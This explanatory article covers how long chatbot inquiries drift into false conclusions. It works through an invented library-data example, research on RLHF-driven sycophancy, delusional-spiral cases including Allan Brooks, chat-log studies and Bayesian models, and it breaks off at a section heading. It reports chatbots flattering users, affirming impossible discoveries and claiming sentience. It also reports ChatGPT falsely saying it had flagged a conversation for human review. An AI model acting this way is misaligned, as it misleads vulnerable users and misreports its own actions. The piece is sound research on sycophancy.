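# When a long AI-assisted inquiry feels productive but has gone off course

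## How a long inquiry with a chatbot works and where it can go wrong

People use AI chatbots to work through theories, data analyses, papers and decisions, and these inquiries can last hours, days or weeks. A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that writes each reply based on the text it is given. Over many exchanges, the user and the model turn a hunch into definitions, then results, then explanations and often a finished document. Sometimes all of this work rests on a mistake made in the first few minutes. This is a compounding error, an early mistake that more and more of the later work depends on. In severe cases, which researchers call delusional spirals, the user grows more confident in a false belief with each exchange.

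### Context and sessions

Each time a user sends a message, the chatbot's software sends the earlier messages to the language model again, and the model writes what comes next. The software has to do this because the model does not remember a conversation as a person would. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". The model's context is everything available to it when it replies: the earlier exchanges, uploaded files, stored notes about the user and the operator's instructions. A session is one continuous conversation whose history stays in the context.

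The user reads each reply as an answer, and the model works from it on the next turn. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide to the company's Claude models, states that each response "becomes part of the input for the next turn". Nothing in that input shows which earlier sentences the user checked and which were guesses, unless somebody has written it down.

The context has a maximum size, up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in current Claude models. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When a conversation nears the limit, the software can have the model summarize the history and then replace the history with the summary, which may lose details. Some chatbots also save notes in one session and insert them at the start of the next. A definition that the user and the model argued over on Monday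 can therefore appear on Thursday as a single line, without any record of the argument.

### An invented inquiry in ten exchanges

Suppose a library volunteer has a spreadsheet of monthly visitor numbers for 60 public libraries over five years. The volunteer has a hunch that a library's visitor numbers recover after a bad month, and asks a chatbot about it.

| Exchange | What happens | Why it looks like progress |
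|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user uploads the spreadsheet and describes the hunch. The model suggests defining "rebound" precisely. | A vague idea becomes a question about data. |
| 2 | The user proposes a definition: the rise from a library's lowest month on record to the month after it. The model calls this clear and adopts it. | The idea is now measurable. |
| 3 | The model calculates the rebound for each library. All 60 have one. | The result has no exceptions. |
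| 4 | The user asks whether deeper slumps bring bigger rebounds. They do, almost one for one. | A second finding fits the first. |
| 5 | The model writes a summary: the data establish a "rebound effect", perhaps due to loyal visitors. | The finding has a name and a cause. |
| 6 | The user adds figures from 45 museums. All 45 rebound. | It looks like a replication. |
| 7 | The user asks for weaknesses. The model raises the seasons and the small branches, corrects for both, and the effect remains. | The finding has survived criticism. |
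| 8 | The model fits a formula that predicts the rebound from the depth of the slump. | The theory makes predictions. |
| 9 | The model connects the formula with research on resilience in ecology and economics. | Other fields seem to agree. |
| 10 | The model writes a draft paper with an abstract, methods and charts. | There is a finished document. |

The error first appears in exchange 2. The month after the lowest month on record cannot be lower than the lowest month on record, whatever the spreadsheet contains. Similarly, if you roll a die thirty times and find the first of the lowest rolls, the next roll will be the same or higher, so this pattern can appear without loyal visitors. Exchange 4 has the same flaw. If visits vary at random around an average, the month after the low point will tend to be near that average, so the deeper the low, the bigger the rise. The museums' figures had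 to show the same pattern, as would rainfall or share prices.

In exchanges 3 and 4 the definition is still visibly a choice, and the user could object to it. In exchange 5 it becomes an assumption. The summary lists the effect as a finding, and the rest of the conversation is about its causes, formula and place in the literature. Nobody asks again whether the effect exists. Correcting the definition in exchange 2 would have taken one sentence, but by exchange 10 it would mean abandoning the paper.

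Most of the steps, such as defining terms, trying a second dataset and asking for objections, are good research practice. But none of the tests here could have shown that the hunch was wrong. Repeating the calculation with the same numbers in shuffled order would have revealed the mistake, because the rebound would still have appeared everywhere.

### How training can favour agreement

A statistician would probably have objected in exchange 2, and a good model might have too. One reason a model may not object is sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with or validating the user ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training.

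Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. The company tunes the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write replies, scores them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. One common signal comes from human ratings. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices and scores new replies in place of the raters. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement more highly.

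Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) magnifies a model's tendency to agree with the user. In their idealised account, the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the training pressure. For example, suppose a user makes a false claim and the model has only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. If the original model agrees 30% of the time and the agreeing reply's reward is one point higher, the trained model agrees about 54% of the time when β is 1 and about 76% when β is 2. If the correcting reply has the higher reward, training reduces agreement. The effect is very small when the original model already gives the same answer nearly every time.

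Reward models often favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a mistaken belief on the user's part, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, though the correcting replies scored higher for most.

Raters may deserve less blame for sycophancy than they usually get. Agreement is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted it as sycophancy only where the reply should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. In the three large collections of human choices it examined, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome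 in all three. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. Results differed for false claims about moral and personal matters. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

Automated graders can create the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and one set rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with instructions that stressed such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions stressed the opposite values. The team chose values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved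 the results in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism exists, but not how large its effect usually is.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

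Information about the user can add to the pressure on a model to agree once it is in use, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from each of 38 people to test how readily models took the user's side when giving personal advice. Profiles distilled from those conversations raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1.

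### Three things that can fail

Sycophancy may explain why the definition went unchallenged in exchange 2, but it does not fully explain why the mistake lasted until exchange 10. Looking separately at the user, the model and the workflow helps explain that.

During a long inquiry, a user can become more confident without getting better evidence. A person is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the judgments they make with 70% confidence are correct. The volunteer might start at 50% and finish at 95%, although nothing in between could have counted against the idea. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that even a perfectly rational person can be misled in this way if they mistake examples chosen to fit their hypothesis for independent evidence. People can also misjudge their own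 performance when AI improves it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that scores rose by about 3 points, while people overestimated their own performance by about 4. The amount of text may also contribute to overconfidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

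Errors in a model's earlier answers can also lead it to make new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, asked them to keep a running total over many turns, and planted wrong answers in the history. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before they answer largely escaped the effect. The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models could keep a counter that rose by one each turn where they had failed to keep the running total. The library case differs from these bookkeeping tests because the definition of rebound, unlike a wrong sum, looks reasonable, and a model that follows it faithfully will calculate everything correctly.

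Even with a cautious user and a capable model, the workflow can fail when a draft, a summary or a saved note becomes the starting point for the next piece of work without anyone checking it. In the example this happens in exchange 5. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes a related hazard, in which a model restates something inaccurately and the restatement becomes the accepted record of what the two sides had agreed. People are also poor at remembering where their material came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues asked 184 people to produce ideas and sentences, some with a chatbot and some without, and a week later asked them which were which. Mixed work was the hardest to attribute. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written it up alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for entirely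 unaided work. Someone who mistakes a model's suggestion for their own earlier conclusion has less reason to check it.

The distinction matters because fixing one failure can leave the others in place. A more sceptical volunteer could still be working from the faulty summary. A better model, given that summary in a new session, would start by treating the effect as established. Even a fresh-context review, in which a new session with none of the history checks the draft, would help only if the reviewing model questioned the definition.

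### What the problem is not

It differs from hallucination, in which a model states an invented fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. In the library example, the visitor numbers are real and the sums are right, so a reader who checked every figure in the draft would find no errors. Batista and Griffiths similarly distinguish hallucination, which introduces falsehoods, from sycophancy, in which the model's selection is biased towards what the user already believes. The two can occur together, and exchange 9 would be a likely place for an invented reference.

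An inquiry can also go off course without anyone deceiving anyone. The volunteer is sincere, and the model's behaviour can be explained without a hidden aim. In its teaching material, Anthropic attributes most incorrect output to missing, wrong or low-quality context, and warns that users who don't know this can easily feel that the model is trying to trick them. Whether AI systems sometimes deceive on purpose is a separate question, and the library case would go wrong in the same way even if they never did.

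The length of an inquiry is not by itself a sign of error. Shapira and colleagues disclose that AI models contributed to the concepts, software and writing of their paper through repeated interaction. The paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, its theorems come with proofs, and its main prediction held up in an experiment that could have contradicted it. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, inappropriate agreement fell slightly, by about 1.5 percentage points, when a long run of unrelated mathematics, science and coding questions came before the user's claim. It rose when the earlier conversation was full of personal detail. An inquiry can also go wrong early, as the library inquiry did by its second exchange.

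## Documented cases of users convinced of false discoveries

The best-documented real cases are much more extreme than the library example. They became known because someone was hurt, and in most of them the user came to believe something impossible. But several began with ordinary work or curiosity.

### Allan Brooks and the world-changing formula

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had been asking ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He had no psychiatric history. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who review his case for a psychiatry podcast, write that he began by discussing thought experiments and came to believe that he had discovered a world-altering mathematical formula. The episode lasted about three weeks in May 2025. By then OpenAI had begun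 to withdraw the April update that made ChatGPT flattering, so that update alone cannot explain what happened.

The most detailed account comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that Brooks's beliefs extended well beyond mathematics. He came to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. ChatGPT encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency and other government bodies.

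The supposed threat to the internet shows how one error can support another. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, reports that Brooks thought his new mathematics was powerful enough to take down the internet. If the mathematics was wrong, there was no threat to report. But by the time the conversation turned to warning the authorities, the focus had shifted from the formula to the threat.

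Brooks often raised doubts. Jutla and colleagues count more than fifty occasions on which ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. He once asked whether it was just hyping him up. The question was sensible, but he was asking the system that had helped build the claim, in conversations that already treated it as a discovery. Contacting the government might have brought in an outside opinion, but ChatGPT had presented this as a way to report a danger rather than to find out whether the danger existed.

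Adler also ran automated classifiers on 200 messages, according to Zeff, a small part of the long exchange. Futurism reports that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in this sample as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

A second chatbot helped end the episode. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks broke free with help from Google Gemini, and If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* says he recovered partly by asking a different model. Both rely on the same *New York Times* profile, so they count as one source. Gemini had not been used in the preceding weeks and would have had only the information Brooks gave it. It was also a different model from a different company, and Brooks was by then worried enough to ask. The case can't show which of these factors mattered most, or whether a new ChatGPT session would have helped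 as much.

Brooks then told ChatGPT that the conversation needed to go to OpenAI immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter internally and had manually raised a flag, and a few hours later it wrote that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. ChatGPT was now supporting Brooks's complaint instead of his discovery, but it was still making things up. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it remembered. Adler drew several proposals for AI companies from the case.

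### From a master's thesis to a psychiatric ward

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensely while working on his master's thesis. He had no personal or family history of mental illness. He gradually began discussing deeply personal matters with it, starting with requests for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, with delusions of grandeur (an inflated belief in one's own importance) and of reference (a belief that unrelated events are about oneself).

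The man's delusions centred on the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had developed a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. As his behaviour became more erratic, he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, against his will. The mania and delusions faded after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

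Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The timing and the absence of earlier illness fit that conclusion. But a first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood, and people who are becoming manic tend to sleep less, talk more and take on grand projects. Long hours with a chatbot could therefore have been an early symptom as well as a cause, and one case is not enough to distinguish the two.

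Work on the thesis gave the man a reason to use the chatbot heavily, and the case summary mentions no mistake in the thesis itself. The false discovery came later, on another subject. His claim that he could predict share prices was unusually easy to test, because he could have written down a forecast and checked it a week later.

### People who had doubts and carried on

Milder cases leave fewer records because they don't lead to hospital stays or press coverage. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the closest first-person evidence, from interviews with nine people who said they had been through a spiral. A poster by Yang and colleagues quotes one person as saying, "I tried to get it to help me analyze the spiral." That person had recognised that something was wrong, yet took the problem back to the chatbot. Another quotation gives a reason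 for carrying on: "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them."

These interviewees said they had been detached from reality, so their cases are not a close match for the library volunteer's. A closer match is a second-hand account about dating in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*. A woman called Amanda was seeing a man who had said he couldn't be serious, and she spent four months asking ChatGPT why he behaved as though he were. The chatbot suggested that he was putting up a false boundary to protect himself and that his behaviour showed his true feelings.

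That reading explained away the man's own statement, which was the best evidence against it. After that, any affection from him counted as support and any distance as self-protection. Amanda came to treat the conversations as proof, until he stopped contacting her. The writer is clear that this was nothing like psychosis. Amanda had reached a wrong conclusion backed by a great deal of text, and something that happened outside the chat corrected it.

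### Nineteen sets of chat logs

Reports of single cases depend on what someone chose to tell. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead analysed the conversations themselves, covering 391,562 messages from 19 users across 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. Where the logs identified the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

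The researchers recruited some of these users through a survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, which asked for volunteers and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The team advertised it through public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English or that they could not easily process. They also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 cases contain delusional material.

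The researchers read samples of the messages and drew up 28 codes to describe them, such as "the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient". They then gave a Gemini model each message, along with the three before it, and had it score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted the message. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for some, including those about self-harm and violence.

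Nine of the 19 users developed new pseudoscientific theories. Based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, one came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another was convinced they had found a new branch of mathematics. Some conversations started with ordinary topics, such as career advice, screenplay writing and brainstorming inventions. One user raised counterevidence from articles and personal contacts in a discussion of AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed it.

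The annotating model classified about 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbot ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, which two researchers checked by hand. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues put the rate of sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages in their introduction and more than 70% in their results. Both figures need careful interpretation because they include messages in which the chatbot only restates what the user has said, as a good interviewer does. These messages make up 36.3% of its output. The paper also gives two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts.

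The annotating model also seems to have applied codes too often. For each code, the researchers checked ten random messages, 280 judgments in all. The model applied the code in 49 of them, while a majority of human raters did so in 25. The sample was small and agreement varied a lot from code to code, but the result suggests that some of the published rates are well above what people would have found. Totals across all the messages are also hard to interpret, because one participant supplied 31% of them and three supplied 57%. The logs are good evidence of what can happen over a long series of chats, but weaker evidence of how often it happens, even among these 19 people.

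### Who was influencing whom

When a user spirals into a false belief while talking with a chatbot, the chatbot may be strengthening the belief, or it may only be repeating back a belief that would have grown anyway. People have long included radio and television in their delusions, but that doesn't mean radio or television caused the illness.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using almost the same set of messages. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades over time. It can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. For each of these four routes, the model estimates how strong the influence is and how many turns it takes to lose half its strength.

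Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, with a half-life of about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but had a half-life of 0.8 turns, and it became the larger of the two after about two turns. Each side's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, with half-lives of around two and a half turns. When the team added up the influence present at each point in the conversations, the chatbot's effect on itself roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message on average, while each of the other effects multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.5. The statistical model fit the data much worse without the chatbot's effect on users.

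This is evidence against the view that the chatbot only echoed the user, but it does not prove causation, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. Their method tests whether one side's earlier messages help to predict the other's later ones, and something outside the conversation can produce the same pattern. If a user who has not slept for two nights opens a conversation about telepathy, both sides may produce delusional messages for an hour, and each side's messages will predict the other's. The labelling could also add to the effect, because the annotating model had the three preceding messages as context when it judged each one, and a delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional.

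An experiment could settle whether chatbots contribute to delusional spirals by randomly assigning people to chatbots that agree or disagree with their delusions, but it would be unethical. Moore, the lead researcher on the chat-log study, answered cautiously when asked about the chatbots' role in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), saying that they "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

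### What the case counts leave out

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found 17 cases described in detail in news articles from April to June 2025 (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Some of those people had moved from practical use to a consuming fixation. Moore and colleagues cite a search of case notes in a large psychiatric service that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

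Adding these figures together could count the same person more than once, because a well-known case can easily appear in a news review, a support group and a research sample. Many of the people Yang and colleagues interviewed also supplied logs to the Stanford study, and some of them had already appeared in the press. Brooks himself helped put the researchers in touch with participants.

The Human Line Project's count has the same limitation. It shows that at least that many people have come forward and blamed a chatbot for harm. It will rise when the group gets publicity, even if spirals are no more frequent than before, and it will miss anyone who is ashamed, still convinced, or unaware that the group exists. It also leaves out people who asked a second chatbot early on, got a sensible answer and forgot about it, and it gives little information about those whose second chatbot told them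 they were right. So Brooks's experience with Gemini shows that a second opinion can help, but not how often.

Researchers would need to know how many people used chatbots in a similar way over the same period to turn a count of cases into a rate. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* tentatively puts the yearly rate of AI psychosis at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people, depending on how strict the definition is. Among 100 million people, that would mean 1,000 to 10,000 cases a year, so a problem that is rare for any one user can still lead to many hospitalizations.

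Even a reliable rate would not show how many of those people would have become ill without a chatbot. That requires a comparison with similar people who did not use one, and none of these collections includes such a group. Prior illness also makes the chatbot's role harder to judge. Brooks and the man with the thesis had no known history, but the 38 patients were already under psychiatric care. In the chat logs, one user reported earlier diagnoses, and the researchers had no medical records for any of the 19. Having no known history also doesn't rule out a vulnerability that had not yet appeared.

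### Delusion and ordinary error

The American psychiatric manual, as Moore and colleagues quote it, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." Mehta and colleagues note that a delusion's clinical seriousness depends less on the presence of a strange belief than on how strongly a person holds it, how much it occupies them and how much distress it causes. Psychiatrists place the over-valued idea, a deeply held belief out of proportion to the evidence, between delusion and normal belief. A psychiatry resident suggests the term in a discussion of *Folie a machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and adds that the usual examples of chatbot spirals don't resemble the patients one would expect to meet in a clinic.

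Brooks is hard to place on this scale. His beliefs were as extreme as many delusions, but he kept asking whether they were true, and he gave them up within weeks after another source contradicted them. A transcript is not enough to determine whether a clinician would have diagnosed a delusion.

The library volunteer's case is much easier to classify as not delusional. A rebound in visitor numbers is a reasonable thing to believe in, and being wrong about it causes no distress and disrupts nobody's life. The chat-log researchers labelled messages as delusional if they contained impossible or highly implausible ideas, so they would have excluded the volunteer's ten exchanges. The interviews, news reports and hospital notes would not have covered such a case either, so the case literature provides almost no evidence of how often healthy people reach wrong results with a chatbot's help. Professional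 researchers' own accounts of such results are a better guide.

The difference also affects what is likely to help. Mehta and colleagues point out that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Someone with a delusion may also need medical care. A healthy person who has made a mistake can usually follow a demonstration of the error, and the shuffling test would probably be enough for the volunteer.

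## How agreement raises confidence without adding evidence

Two papers from 2026 show mathematically how a chatbot can make a healthy, careful person certain of something false. Batista and Griffiths worked out what happens when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess, and tested the idea on 557 people. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated long conversations between a rational user and a sycophantic chatbot. Both papers use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief.

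### Bayes' rule

Suppose you have a bag of five balls. It holds either three red balls and two blue ones, or two red and three blue, and at first both seem equally likely. You draw a ball without looking, note its colour and put it back. Bayes' rule gives your new belief in a hypothesis h after you see data d:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(h) is your belief beforehand, p(d | h) is the chance of seeing that data if h is true, and p(d) is the overall chance of seeing it. The rule is easier to use with odds, because you just multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than the other. A red ball comes up 3/5 of the time from the mostly red bag and 2/5 of the time from the mostly blue one, so the ratio is 1.5. Even odds therefore become 1.5 to 1, which is a belief of 60%. A second red ball raises it to 69%,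 and a blue ball after that would bring it back to 60%.

These numbers are right only if you draw at random. If a friend looks into the bag and picks out a red ball on purpose, the likelihood ratio is 1, because your friend could have done that with either bag. Your belief should stay at 50%. But if you don't know that your friend looked, you will do the same arithmetic correctly and move to 60%, even though you have learned nothing about which bag it is.

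### Examples that fit the user's guess

In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, the chatbot gives examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased source would give examples typical of the world as it is. The user doesn't know this and applies Bayes' rule as if the source were unbiased.

In the bag example, it is as if your friend asks which bag you think you have, then draws a ball at random from a spare bag of that kind without opening the real one. Suppose you are 60% confident that you have the mostly red bag, and you name it with a probability of 60%. Your friend's ball then has a 52% chance of being red, which raises your confidence to 69%, and a 48% chance of being blue, which lowers it to 50%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average to 60%, where you started.

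The same thing happens with any set of hypotheses and any kind of data. Each example turns up exactly as often as the user already expected, so the average belief afterwards, adding over all possible examples, is

Σ p(d) × p(h | d) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

Across many users, then, the average belief stays where it began, however long the conversations last, but individual beliefs move towards certainty. One ball moves a belief of 50% by ten points but barely moves a belief near 0% or 100%, so over time beliefs collect near those extremes. If a thousand people start at 50%, about 500 will end up almost certain that they have the mostly red bag, and about 500 almost certain that they have the mostly blue one, whichever bag they really have.

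The result about the average assumes that the user draws a new hypothesis each round from their current belief, while the result that a user grows confident in a particular hypothesis assumes that the hypothesis stays fixed. If you name the mostly red bag every time, your friend always draws from a mostly red bag, and your belief tends to rise, taking about 60 balls on average to pass 99%. The library volunteer is closer to the fixed case, because the hunch about rebounds never changed.

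### A test with the 2-4-6 puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In the original version, people learn that the sequence 2-4-6 follows a hidden rule. They propose other sequences and hear whether each one fits. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and then try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24.

Psychologists call this a positive test strategy, testing a hypothesis on cases that you expect to fit it. It is often sensible, because if your guess is too broad, some of those cases will fail and show you the mistake. But if your guess is too narrow, all of them will succeed. Wason's rule was any three rising numbers, so 8-10-12 could not reveal the mistake, whereas 1-2-3 would have.

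In the new version, the hidden rule was "even numbers", and each person saw sequences from one of five chatbot versions. One gave sequences that fit the person's guess, another gave sequences that broke it, a third was a default GPT model with no special instructions, and a fourth gave random sequences of even numbers.

Of the people who saw random sequences, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default model. The groups also differed in how their confidence changed between the first round and the third:

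| Source of the sequences | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that confirmed the guess | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | +5.4 |
| Chatbot that contradicted the guess | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 |

Counting shows why a confirming example can be so persuasive. Suppose each sequence is three even numbers from 2 to 20, in any order and with repeats allowed. There are 1,000 such sequences, and only eight go up by two. Someone who thinks the examples are drawn at random from the true rule should therefore consider 8-10-12 to be 125 times as likely if the rule is "going up by two" as it would be if the rule allowed all 1,000. Starting from even odds, that one example would take them above 99% confidence. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the person had suggested "going up by two", they would have seen it whether or not the guess was right, so it is no evidence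 for the guess. A random draw such as 14-4-10 would rule the guess out.

The experiment is better evidence that the default chatbot preserved people's misplaced confidence than that it increased their confidence. People who used it became only 5.4 points more confident on average, and results varied widely (standard deviation 22.7 points). The large difference was between them and the people who saw random sequences, whose confidence fell sharply.

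Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default model behaved much like one told to confirm the user's guess. Confidence did not differ significantly between those two groups (p = 0.159), but that alone does not show they were the same. The groups also passed an equivalence test, but its margin was 11.3 points, about twice the default group's entire rise in confidence. The two may well be similar, but the test does not rule out a moderate difference.

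Dropout was also uneven across the groups, and the main analysis of confidence covers 512 of the 557 people. If people who found the random sequences frustrating were more likely to leave, those who remained may have been better at the puzzle, which would make the figure of 29.5% too high. The task was also only three rounds of an abstract puzzle with little at stake, which is very different from spending weeks on a theory one cares about.

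Also, no chatbot could provide the equivalent of the random sequences in a real inquiry. The researchers could supply unbiased examples of the rule because they knew the rule. When nobody knows the answer, the nearest substitute is data selected without using the hypothesis.

It is not clear why the default model gave confirming examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request for examples of it, that training may reward agreement, and that a model continuing a text may favour examples consistent with that text. They did not test which of these matters most. If the first is important, a user might get better examples by asking for sequences that could break the rule.

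### A simulated conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra and colleagues modelled a conversation that can go on for much longer. The user wants to know which of two answers to a question is true. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing between the two answers in proportion to how strongly they believe each one.
2. The chatbot privately collects several pieces of data on the question.
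3. The chatbot reports one piece. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random, and so treats each report like a ball from the bag. Suppose each piece of data has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one. Every message that supports an answer then multiplies the odds on it by 1.5, and every message against it divides them by 1.5. What matters is the net number of confirming messages, meaning those for the answer minus those against. Four net messages take a user from 50% to 84%, and eight take them to 96%. Eleven bring them just short of 99%, and with twelve they pass it:

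1.5¹² ≈ 130, and 130 / 131 ≈ 99.2%

An impartial chatbot will rarely cause this by accident. Its messages support the true answer more often than the false one, so the chance that a user ever receives twelve more messages for the false answer than for the true one is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

If a chatbot always flatters and can make up data, it supports the user's first opinion even when that opinion is false, and the user's belief in it rises to 60%. The user is then more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, and the chatbot will support it again. In about 19% of conversations, the user would reach 99% certainty within the first twelve rounds without seeing a single message for the other side. Half of those users would be certain of the false answer.

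A chatbot that picks the most flattering report every time is more persuasive than the one in Batista and Griffiths's analysis, which gives typical examples of what the user believes. Typical examples sometimes point the other way, so it would take about 60 messages of them to persuade the user as much as the most flattering reports can in twelve.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate and counted how often the user became more than 99% confident in the false answer, which they called a catastrophic spiral. Even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, these spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At 100%, half of the simulated users ended in one, according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. That is the expected share, because a chatbot that always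 invents supporting data would produce the same conversations whichever answer was true.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They limited the chatbot to true reports and warned the user that it might be sycophantic.

| | Chatbot that can invent data | Chatbot limited to true data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals rise with the sycophancy rate, up to half of conversations | Fewer spirals, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot at a rate of 10% |
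| Warned user | Far fewer spirals; significantly more than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 10% to 50%, with a decline from about 60% | Fewer than for a naive user; significantly more than with an impartial chatbot at rates of 20% and above |

Both remedies help, and the warning helps a great deal. But neither removes the effect of sycophancy, even when the researchers combine them.

### How true statements can mislead

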